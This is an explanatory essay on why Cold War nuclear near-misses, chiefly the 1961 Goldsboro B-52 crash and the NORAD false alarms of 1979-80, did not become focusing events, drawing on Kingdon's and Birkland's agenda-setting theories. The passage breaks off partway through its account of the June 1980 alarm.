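# Nuclear near-misses that did not become focusing events: Goldsboro, the NORAD false alarms, Petrov and Able Archer 83

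## What turns an event into a focusing event?

A nuclear near-miss is an event that could have ended in a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not, whether through safeguards, judgement or luck. Several happened during the Cold War. In January 1961 a US B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell without a nuclear explosion. In November 1979 and June 1980 computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for attack, reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. In September 1983 a satellite system reported US missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which some Soviet officials may have thought was cover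 for a real attack.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time and can move it up the political agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska with breaking a long deadlock in the US Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. No public re-examination of nuclear policy followed any of the four near-misses, perhaps because governments kept them secret, because the public learned of them too late, or because nobody outside could see any harm. The reason also matters for the companies that train the most capable AI models, which tend to learn of their own incidents before anyone else does.

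### Alert and early warning

The four incidents arose from how the nuclear powers kept and guarded their weapons. A nuclear force's alert level is its readiness to fire, which depends on how many crews are on duty, how many weapons are loaded, and how many minutes separate an order from a launch. High alert makes it harder for an enemy to destroy the force on the ground, but it also means that crews handle live weapons every day. The United States went furthest with airborne alert, which kept nuclear-armed bombers continuously in flight until 1968, and some of those bombers crashed.

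Early warning means watching for an incoming attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines as missiles launch, and radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. Computers combine the readings and pass them to officers, who must decide whether the attack is real. They have little time, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes far less. A mistake is most dangerous where a government is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

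### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, a US political scientist, set out the first of the two theories that matter here in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy to learn why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated officials' attention to problems, experts' work on answers and officials' choice of an answer as separate streams, which run at their own speeds and can come in any order. He rejected the common-sense view that the three happen in sequence and end with officials picking the best answer.

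The problem stream holds everything that competes for officials' attention. Statistics and feedback from existing programmes can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push", which a disaster can supply. Attention to even a major event may fade quickly unless the event reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate, often for years, and revise until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. This takes much longer than a burst of public attention lasts, so a proposal usually has to exist before the event. Its advocates, whom the literature calls policy entrepreneurs, wait in and around government for a problem to attach it to.

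The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and who holds office. Sometimes only an election changes it.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them. They also report that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know a solution already exists.

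Kingdon was describing domestic politics, with its hearings, lobbies and votes. US presidents can usually raise an issue but cannot get a major change through Congress alone, though Cairney and Zahariadis say foreign policy may be an exception. Nuclear weapons policy is close to that exception, because a small group of officials can change how bombers fly or how missiles are kept ready without a hearing, or can decide to leave things as they are.

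### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely. It could mean a crisis, a symbol that caught on, or something that had happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and needed a definition tight enough to test. A potential focusing event, as Birkland defined it, meets four conditions:

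- It is "sudden" and "relatively rare".
- One can reasonably call it "harmful or revealing the possibility of potentially greater future harms".
- The harm, actual or suggested, falls or could fall on a "definable geographical area or community of interest".
- It is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously".

The second condition appears in two versions. Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015) quotes it as above, while DeLeo and colleagues quote the same page without the words "potentially greater". Both versions include events that have not yet hurt anyone, so a near-miss can qualify. Looser summaries leave out potential harm. Even Birkland's conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) shortens the condition to "harmful" at one point, before giving the fuller sense a few pages later.

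An event is called a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell how much attention it will focus until its effects have played out. Birkland looked for those effects in the two years after an event.

The third condition fits Goldsboro, a populated place, better than it fits the false alarms. A war started by a computer error would not have been confined to one area. DeLeo and colleagues, who checked the COVID-19 pandemic against each part of the definition, counted its global reach as a point against its fitting. Birkland also lets "place" mean an organisation or a country, so the false alarms would meet the condition, but only barely.

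Secrecy violates the fourth condition, that officials and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. DeLeo and colleagues applied this condition strictly, judging that the pandemic failed it because US health officials knew of the new virus at least a week before the general public did. By that standard, a near-miss that stays classified for years clearly fails.

Whether officials and the public learn of an event at the same time affects how each can respond. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, observed that after an event some groups try to widen the dispute and others try to contain it. When everyone learns at once, officials have to answer questions before they have agreed on an account. If officials learn first, they can investigate, fix the fault and settle on an explanation without facing public questions.

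The pandemic complicates this, because it dominated the news and the US Congress without meeting the criteria of suddenness, place or simultaneity. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and the third quarter of 2020. Harm on that scale can apparently make up for not meeting those criteria. A near-miss does far less harm than the disaster it might have become, and sometimes none. The Goldsboro crash killed three of the bomber's crew and scattered wreckage over farmland, but an onlooker could not tell from the wreckage how close the bombs had come to a nuclear explosion. The public learns how close a near-miss came to disaster only if somebody discloses it.

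### Five steps from an event to a policy

Together, Kingdon's and Birkland's theories imply a chain from event to policy that can break at any step, though neither wrote it down in quite this form.

1. Insiders recognise the danger. They may instead file the event as routine, or take years to work out how close it came (the recognition lag).
2. The public learns of it. Classification can prevent this altogether or put it off (the disclosure lag, which runs until the public knows how dangerous the event was, and not merely that something happened).
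3. People read the event as a failure of policy. They may read it as bad luck, or as a success.
4. Someone offers a remedy that a government could adopt.
5. The political moment allows it.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 ran into trouble at the third step. Some of the reactor's fuel melted, and the whole country knew about it. But the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, as Birkland notes in the 2019 paper. Representatives of the nuclear industry went before Congress far more readily than oil companies did after the Exxon Valdez spill, and they argued that layers of redundant safety equipment had done their job. The oil companies had oiled birds and blackened beaches to explain, and preferred to talk about oil spills in general. (Lobbying is only part of the reason why people take a near-miss for proof that the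 safeguards work; psychology supplies another.)

Three Mile Island also shows how an event's effect can be overstated. Birkland cites earlier research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the nuclear industry's old political protection had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident. Many people nonetheless believe that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

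The September 11 attacks are the clearest case of the fourth step. Congress was able to pass the USA Patriot Act soon afterwards because the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Much as Kingdon would have predicted, the law came before the findings of the official commission on the attacks, which did not report until 2004.

School shootings in the United States repeatedly get past the first three steps. They are widely known, and nobody calls them a success. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found many explanations in the news and in Congress for the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, from guns to video games to lax parenting. The laws that followed provided harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which Congress could readily legislate on.

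A remedy and a willing government have to be in place when the public learns of the event and sees it as a failure, so the five numbered conditions are not successive steps. They have to coincide because conditions in one stream can change before the others are ready. This makes an event disclosed late less likely to become a focusing event. By the time the secret comes out, the government may have retired the weapon, the officials responsible may have left office, and the reformers who could have used the story may have lost their argument years earlier.

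Insiders who understand the danger can also change policy privately. The event then has political consequences without becoming a focusing event, and a search through newspapers and congressional hearings will miss it.

### Technical repairs and changes of policy

Officials nearly always change something after a bad scare, so it matters which changes count as a result. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish instrumental learning, in which officials ask whether their existing tools work and adjust them, from social learning, in which they reconsider what the problem is and what causes it. A new law doesn't prove that either has happened, since many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes. Most of the COVID-19 laws of 2020 paid for relief and testing or loosened rules. For example, Congress rewrote the terms of a federal loan scheme after small businesses complained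 about them. By the time DeLeo and colleagues wrote, it had not changed the institutions that would have to prevent the next pandemic.

For nuclear weapons, a technical repair is a new part, an added safety switch or an extra check before a warning goes up the chain of command. The weapons, war plans and alert levels stay as they were. A large policy change would be grounding the armed bombers, giving up the option to launch on warning or agreeing to cut arsenals. A good repair might well prevent more deaths than a treaty, but engineers can make it quietly and within an existing budget, while a large policy change needs a political decision. Repairs are therefore poor evidence that an event focused attention outside the organisation where it happened.

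### How well the theory has held up

Focusing-event theory has explained attention better than it has predicted reform. Birkland's 1998 article on natural disasters and industrial accidents found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. Birkland's 2019 paper is much more cautious about what comes next. It calls Birkland's earlier account, in which events teach policymakers about the "real" problem, "at best incomplete", and accepts that an event may produce no change of any kind. More information does not always make a cause clearer. The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport checks and broke into cockpits. These seem like specific failures, but the attacks set off debate on nearly every aviation security idea already in circulation.

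Later researchers have also moved away from single events. DeLeo and colleagues cite 2017 work by Kristin O'Donovan, which found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows and that experience builds up over several. Warnement makes a similar case about aviation, where the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and the loss of TWA flight 800 had already put many proposals "on the shelf" before September 2001. Kingdon had noticed something similar in the 1970s, when transport experts brought up air accidents only in the 1979 interviews, after two dramatic crashes within a year. If this is right, secrecy keeps an event from drawing attention itself and also from adding to the effect of others. The Petrov alarm and Able Archer 83 came about six weeks apart, but the public had heard of neither danger and so could not connect them.

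Kingdon's framework is still widely used. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on it to explain why some issues reach the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and repeated the complaint that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. About two-thirds of those articles were on health, governance and the environment. Defence was one of sixteen fields that together made up the last 19 per cent. So scholars have probably tested the framework mostly on cases where the public could see what had happened, and there is less evidence that it explains events a government hid.

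The broadest recent test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared 85 countries over eight years. It found no general association between the frequency or severity of natural hazards (measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected) and later improvements in countries' policies for reducing disaster risk, after allowing for income, hazard type and the initial quality of those policies. Floods and earthquakes differ from nuclear alarms, and eight years may be too short for some reforms. But if disasters with thousands of visible victims so often leave policy unchanged, the lack of reform after Goldsboro or the NORAD alarms cannot by itself show that secrecy was to blame, because reform may have been unlikely anyway.

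## How close did the Goldsboro bombs come to exploding, and what was the public told?

The Goldsboro crash weakens the argument that secrecy explains the lack of reform. North Carolina newspapers reported on the day of the crash that the bomber had carried two nuclear weapons. Officials did not disclose how close one of the weapons had come to exploding, but the physicist Ralph Lapp published a roughly correct account of this the following year.

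### The crash

H. D. Bickelman of the Sandia Corporation, which designed the electrical and safety parts of US nuclear bombs, reached the area less than a day after the accident and reconstructed the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). The B-52 was on airborne alert over the Atlantic with a crew of eight. During mid-air refuelling, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing and broke away. The bomber's base, Seymour Johnson, told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. Then the hole in the wing apparently tore open, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

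The pilot still had control, so the base ordered a landing. Normal procedure was to rehearse the landing at about 10,000 feet to check that the aircraft would respond. During this rehearsal the pilot lost control, and all or part of a wing apparently came off. The crew baled out, and five lived and three died. The survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they jumped and that the switches were in their normal safe positions. The aircraft crashed at about half past midnight on 24 January 1961, scattering wreckage along a mile and a half of farmland.

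Searchers soon found one bomb, which the official reports call Weapon 1, standing upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute hanging in nearby trees. Weapon 2 had fallen without a working parachute and left a crater 5 feet deep and 9 feet across. People at the site first assumed that its high explosive had gone off. Bickelman and the other investigators dug out the parts and concluded that it had not. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), still described an explosion. The diggers never recovered Weapon 2's secondary, the part that holds the fusion fuel, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

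### How a Mark 39 was meant to fire

Both bombs were of a type called the Mark 39 Mod 2, with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In earlier designs the crew kept the nuclear material apart from the high explosive until it was time to attack. The Mark 39 was a "sealed-pit" weapon, complete at all times, so its safety depended mainly on pins and electrical switches. In a real attack the sequence would have run like this:

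1. The crew pulls out the safing pins with a lanyard that runs from the crew compartment to the bomb. The pins hold the bomb's arming rods in place.
2. Two crew members operate separate controls in the aircraft. Together these send a 28-volt signal that turns the arm/safe switch, inside the bomb, from "safe" to "arm".
3. The bomb drops, and the arming rods slide out. This sets off the Bisch generator, a device that produces a single electrical pulse, and the pulse starts a low-voltage battery and a timer.
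4. When the bomb has fallen far enough, a pressure switch closes and current reaches the arm/safe switch. If that switch is at "arm", the current goes on to close another one, the high-voltage safing switch.
5. After 42 seconds the timer starts the high-voltage battery. The battery charges the firing unit, but only if the high-voltage safing switch has closed.
6. The nose strikes the ground and crushes a contact, and the firing unit discharges into the detonators.

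Only the first two steps needed a person. The rest followed automatically from the bomb's fall.

### What happened inside each bomb

Bickelman's report goes through the recovered parts one at a time.

| Part | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
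| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts broken |

As the aircraft broke apart, the lanyards, which were fixed in the crew compartment, tightened and pulled the pins out. No crew member had pulled them. The pin holes on Weapon 1 were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as they would have if someone had pulled them on purpose.

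Weapon 1 fell from about 9,000 feet under its parachute, which gave the timer long enough to run its full 42 seconds. The pressure switch closed and the high-voltage battery fired. By the time the nose hit the ground, the weapon had completed every automatic step that did not depend on the arm/safe switch. But that switch was set to "safe" and had passed no current to the high-voltage safing switch, so the firing unit had no charge to send to the detonators.

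Weapon 2 seems to have left the aircraft much lower, at perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 feet, and it fell fast. It hit the ground about half a minute before the timer would have started the high-voltage battery, and without that battery it could not have detonated at any switch setting. The switch's indicator read "arm", but when investigators opened the switch, they found that the rotating discs had broken away from the contacts. All the evidence indicated that the contacts had never moved to the armed position. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a more detailed Sandia analysis by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland that same month found that the impact had turned the indicator drum to "arm" and wrecked the contacts that the bomb needed to detonate.

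### One switch

Bickelman was not alarmed. He wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and that Sandia's parts in Weapon 1 had done what one would expect in a bomb that left the aircraft with its switch on "safe". De Montmollin and Hoagland were more worried, mostly about the lanyards. The Air Force already had a modification that would remove the lanyards but had not yet applied it to either bomb, and the two engineers urged the Air Force to hurry.

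Eight years later, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reassessed the accident in a secret two-page memo. He called it "Goldsboro Revisited, or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb", after the subtitle of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the Mark 39. One was useless once the bomb was in the air, and two others had failed. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a major catastrophe.

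Jones did not dispute what Bickelman had found in the mud, but he asked what else the break-up might have done. He wrote that a B-52 disintegrating in flight is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion" (quoted in The Commercial Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013). The wire that carried the arming signal ran through the same airframe. Jones thought it "credible" that a short circuit could have put current on that wire, in which case the bomb could have exploded with its nuclear yield. Several safeguards give much less protection than you would expect from their number if one accident can defeat them all, and here a single structural failure had already pulled the pins and dropped the bombs.

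Other evidence suggests that the switch was easy to turn by accident. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein published, an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which such switches operated by accident, and says the Goldsboro bombs were fortunate to have avoided the problem. According to the 1987 Sandia review, any 28-volt source could drive the switch's motor, and it was hard to see how anyone could be sure that stray current would never reach a wire that might be tens of feet long. The review concluded that Weapon 1 would have detonated if its switch had moved to "arm" before the aircraft broke up.

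Michael Maggelet, who co-wrote a history of US nuclear weapons accidents from declassified records, rejects this account. In *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation* (2013), he argues that neither bomb was anywhere near exploding, because the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps before they could arm and drop a bomb, and that three switches were still protecting Weapon 1. His case is sound for Weapon 2, which he treats as the centre of the controversy, but much weaker for Weapon 1. One of the three switches is the pressure switch, and Bickelman had found all its contacts closed. Another, the high-voltage safing switch, was at "safe" but would have closed if the arm/safe switch had let current through. Only the arm/safe switch was an independent barrier.

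Maggelet also accepts that these switches operated accidentally about three dozen times. He considers those incidents harmless because none of the bombs had a charged firing unit. That would be true of a bomb that stayed in its rack, but Weapon 1 was falling, with its timer running and its batteries about to fire. His stronger argument is that the bomb's own batteries could not turn the arm/safe switch, which needed power from the aircraft. If so, a short circuit could have armed Weapon 1 only before it broke free of the aircraft's wiring, a short period that still included the moments when the airframe was tearing apart.

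So "one switch away" is a fair description of Weapon 1, but we can't calculate how likely the switch was to fail, because nobody has published the total number of flights or loadings to compare with the thirty-odd accidental operations. Chuck Hansen, a historian of US nuclear weapons, wrote in a November 2000 email that the bomb could not have fired, since nothing had moved the switch, but that he knew of no other accident that had come so close to a full nuclear explosion. ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe?* reproduces the email.

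Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense days before the crash, took the more pessimistic view long before Jones did. At a meeting of defence and State Department officials in January 1963, he argued against allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons without the president's order, partly because of the danger of accidents. According to the official record, he described two crashes, in North Carolina and Texas, where "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Texas accident was probably the 1958 crash of a B-47 near Abilene, in which the high explosive in another Mark 39 went off without a nuclear yield.

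An explosion at Goldsboro would have been at ground level, drawing up soil and producing heavy fallout. Wellerstein estimated that hazardous contamination could have covered tens of thousands of square miles, with fatal levels over nearly a thousand. The explosion could also have looked like an attack. Sandia had warned in a secret 1959 study that officials might mistake an accident for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

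### What the newspapers printed in 1961

The Air Force issued press releases at once, and the local evening papers ran the story on the day of the crash. According to Bickelman, who followed the coverage, they gave the details of the accident known at the time and reported the two nuclear weapons. They also printed a statement that both weapons were safe and that there was no radiation hazard. The local papers ran some human-interest stories on the second day, then dropped the subject as no longer newsworthy. Bickelman thought the Air Force had handled its public relations very competently.

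By his own chronology, though, searchers did not definitely locate Weapon 2 until late on Friday, three days after the crash. By then the papers had lost interest. When the Air Force assured the public that both bombs were safe, it had not yet found one of them, and its own people suspected that the high explosive in that bomb had detonated. The assurance about radiation turned out to be correct. The claim that both bombs were safe was also true in the narrow sense that neither could now explode, but it left out what had happened to Weapon 1 as it fell.

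The Air Force was not always so open about nuclear accidents. Officials decided case by case whether to admit that an aircraft had been carrying a nuclear weapon, depending on the risk to the public and the likelihood of alarm. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, told ibiblio that "we only reported the ones that we had to report". Goldsboro was probably one of those, because wreckage was scattered across the fields and crews were digging a deep hole in a farmer's land.

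The technical findings went to far fewer people. Bickelman's eight-page report existed in 21 copies, for the weapons laboratories, the Atomic Energy Commission and the military. Security officials may have had good reason to protect some of it, since describing how the safeguards failed also reveals how the bomb works. But specialists had also worried about public reaction. The 1959 Sandia study listed, among the dangers of an accidental detonation, public and diplomatic reactions that might lead to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Nothing in the Goldsboro records links that worry to the press statements of 1961, but a frank account of Weapon 1 would have invited such a reaction, particularly against airborne alert.

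### Lapp's version, and fifty years of doubt

Lapp had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and later wrote critically about nuclear policy. In *Kill and Overkill* (1962) he said, without explaining how he knew, that each Goldsboro bomb had six interlocking safety mechanisms, that the fall had set off five of them, and that "only a single switch" had prevented an explosion.

Jones's memo responded to this passage. Macdonald (2013), a blogger who compared the two, lists Jones's corrections. Lapp had given the yield as 24 megatons, ten times the figure Jones used (and well above the 3.8 megatons later writers give). There were four safety mechanisms, not six, and the order in which they operated did not matter in the way Lapp had supposed. Jones complained that Lapp lacked objectivity and accuracy and might be misusing his sources, but conceded that "the central point is correctly stated".

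Sandia therefore had written confirmation from its own head of weapons safety by 1969, and kept it secret for another 44 years. Meanwhile, the military kept insisting that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Nearly Nuked North Carolina*. Newspaper readers in the 1960s had to choose between the Air Force and a critic, Lapp, who had overstated the bomb's power about sixfold. Secrecy stopped everyone else from checking Lapp's claim, and his mistakes made it easy to dismiss.

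Better-placed witnesses later came forward. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon adviser who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told *Mother Jones* magazine in April 1981 that he had seen a classified document confirming Lapp's account. McNamara then told a press conference that the arming mechanism had six or seven steps to go through and "went through all but one". Accounts differ on whether he said this in 1981 or 1983; ibiblio cites the front page of the *Greensboro Daily News* as the source. By 2000 ibiblio had also put Hansen's summary online, in which he wrote that, according to official reports, Weapon 1 had completed three of its four arming steps. This essentially matched Jones's count and was available thirteen years before anyone outside the government published Jones's memo.

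Specialists did pay attention to the accident. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, apparently relying on Lapp, called Goldsboro "perhaps the single most important example in the published literature" of an accident that nearly became a catastrophe. Other experts doubted this, including Dietrich Schroeer, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, who thought that neither bomb could have gone off by accident.

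Secrecy is a good explanation for the 1960s. It is a poor one for the 1980s, when a former Secretary of Defense had confirmed the story in public and it still changed very little. By that time the US had stopped flying armed bombers on continuous patrol and had retired the Mark 39, and its engineers had been working for years on better safety devices. There was no obvious remedy left to demand for this particular danger. Nor had there been much to see in the first place. The crash killed three airmen, which was terrible but not unusual for the Cold War Air Force, and left a hole in a field. (Palomares and Thule, where later B-52 crashes scattered plutonium over foreign territory, were harder to ignore.)

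This makes the disclosure lag hard to measure. The public learned of the crash within a day. It could read the alarming version of the accident within two years, hear a senior official confirm it after about 20, and read an expert's contemporary judgement after 52. The crash met Birkland's condition of simultaneity, but the fact that made it important, how close the bombs came to exploding, did not.

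### The releases of 2013 and 2014

The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo through a freedom of information request while writing *Command and Control*, a book about nuclear weapons accidents. The *Guardian* published the memo in September 2013, and news outlets around the world reported the story. DW's *Singularly assured destruction* called the memo the first conclusive evidence of how close the country had come to disaster.

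The reaction was cooler in North Carolina. A writer on the University of North Carolina Libraries blog wondered why everyone was so interested when Jessica Sedgwick, a local historian, had told the story quite well five years earlier. A commenter replied that the new part was the opinion of a leading weapons safety expert, which contradicted the government's public line. Macdonald had similarly concluded that the story was old but the confirmation was new. The confirmation still mattered, because after 2013 a sceptic could no longer dismiss the story by pointing to Lapp's errors and had to argue with Sandia's own safety supervisor.

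Many people still dismissed the danger. Wellerstein noticed in online discussions that some readers had confused Goldsboro with a bomb lost off Georgia in 1958. Others assumed that fears of an accidental explosion were exaggerated, repeating the standard argument that an atomic bomb is hard to set off by chance because all its explosive charges have to fire together. That argument applies to a fire or a knock that sets off part of the explosive, but not to Weapon 1, where the danger was that the bomb's own firing circuit would trigger every charge at the right moment.

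In June 2014 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that collects declassified records, published a redacted version of de Montmollin and Hoagland's analysis. It announced that a multi-megaton bomb had been "virtually 'armed'" when it hit the ground. The phrase referred to Weapon 2 and its misleading indicator, but the editor had mistaken Weapon 2 for the one that had come closer to exploding. Schlosser pointed out the mistake, and the Archive corrected its text two days later but kept the headline. Local news sites carried a CNN report that quoted the headline, including WTKR, which published it as *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014). Sedgwick had made the same error. Even specialists with the documents in front of them confused the two bombs, which may help explain why the argument had stayed muddled for so long, with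 one side defending a claim about Weapon 1 and the other refuting a claim about Weapon 2.

The Department of Energy released Bickelman's engineering report and a much less censored copy of the other Sandia analysis only in 2021, in response to a request from the website Government Attic. The National Security Archive (2022) concluded that both supported Jones, because Weapon 1 had gone through its normal arming sequence as it fell, apart from the arm/safe switch.

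The releases gave national politicians little to act on. Jones had judged that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role", but the Air Force had given up airborne alert the year before he wrote that, and 45 years before the public could read it. Schlosser, who thought that several current weapons still had unsettling features, used the history to argue that a country with nuclear weapons should spend whatever it takes to make them safe. Wellerstein, who considered current weapons much safer than the Mark 39, thought that this proposal would please nobody, because people on the left wanted to get rid of the weapons rather than modernise them, and people on the right did not want to talk about safety.

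The official account later changed, at least in one part of the government. In *Brush with Catastrophe*, a blog post hosted by the US National Archives, archives technician Hancock writes that the United States "almost nuked itself". This differs greatly from the Air Force's assurances in 1961, although a blog post by an archives technician is not an admission by the Defense Department.

In North Carolina the memo has mostly become part of local history. A roadside marker in the town of Eureka, a few miles from the crash site, is headed "Nuclear Mishap" and says that "widespread disaster" was averted and three crewmen died. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* described the marker as already standing when the memo was in the news, so the memo's release may have had nothing to do with it. The memo's influence is easier to see in the Levine Museum of the New South's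 *Goldsboro Document*, a school exercise in which pupils read Jones's text and answer a question about what prevented the explosion.

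## Why did the NORAD false alarms of 1979-80 lead to computer repairs and little else?

The public learned of NORAD's false alarms within days, whereas a reliable account of the Goldsboro bombs took decades to appear. US newspapers had reported the alarm of 9 November 1979 by 11 November. The *Washington Post* reported the alarm of 3 June 1980 three days after it happened, and in October of that year two senators published an official inquiry. If secrecy was the main reason near-misses did not change policy, these alarms had a much better chance than Goldsboro of changing it. They led to a test centre, some new circuits and stricter checks on messages, but the United States still kept its missiles ready to launch within minutes.

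### Four command posts and three kinds of call

Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, and Goldwater, a Republican from Arizona, ran the inquiry. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a network of four command posts. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The Pentagon had its own post and a backup in Maryland.

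The warning satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their readings straight to all four posts. Other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers combined all the readings and sent the result to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's display of a submarine attack against one drawn directly from the sensors, and in both years that comparison exposed the error.

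When something looked odd, the posts held one of three kinds of emergency call. In a missile display conference, duty officers discussed the reading. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered initial steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted these calls from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, most of them because a satellite had picked up something hot that was not a threatening missile. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four events went to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place. The four were:

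- 3 October 1979: a radar on the west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine.
- 9 November 1979: test data appeared on the live warning screens.
- 15 March 1980: Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. The possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.
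- 3 June 1980: a faulty chip sent out false missile counts.

Colonel William Odom, who wrote that note on the March launches, was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The White House switchboard connected him to these calls at any hour, and his memos record some from before the senators' count began. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute conference in June 1978, the third that year, which ended when NORAD found a computer mistake. Three months earlier, in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) had passed on to Carter the Pentagon's assurance that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the latest in December 1976.

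### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack meant for testing had got onto the display officers used for real warnings, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The officers at NORAD couldn't tell at first that the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

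Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained this to Carter in a secret report. Odom drafted its covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensor data did not match NORAD's screen. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the submarine missiles on the screen. The conference agreed in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

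By then some aircraft had already taken off. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post, a converted airliner from which the president would run a nuclear war, left its base near Washington without the president or Brown on board. Accounts differ on the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, describes missile crews at their highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to a higher state of alert. His account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the commanders, although he also had a department to defend. Government records later published by the National Security Archive differ from his account on timing. In its heading for them, the Archive states that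 NORAD concluded, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared, that an attack was under way.

Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. The test software had moved "inexplicably" into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The wrong-tape story suggested operator error, but the real problem was that NORAD did its development testing on its live warning computer. When Senator Hart visited NORAD that December and asked why, the briefers said they had wanted a separate test computer but could not get the money.

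### The 2s of June 1980

The next fault was in the equipment that carried NORAD's messages. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo that Brown sent to Carter on 7 June, dates the first alarm in the series to 28 May. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Pentagon's backup post in Maryland showed 9,000. The officers took no action. The public did not learn of this alarm until the government declassified the memo many years later.

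The alarm of 3 June lasted over half an hour. Brown's memo and the Hart-Goldwater report together give this sequence:

- At about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines. Eighteen seconds later there were more, and the count soon reached 200.
- Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller had sent the crews of the alert bombers and tankers to their aircraft to start engines. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.
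- Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
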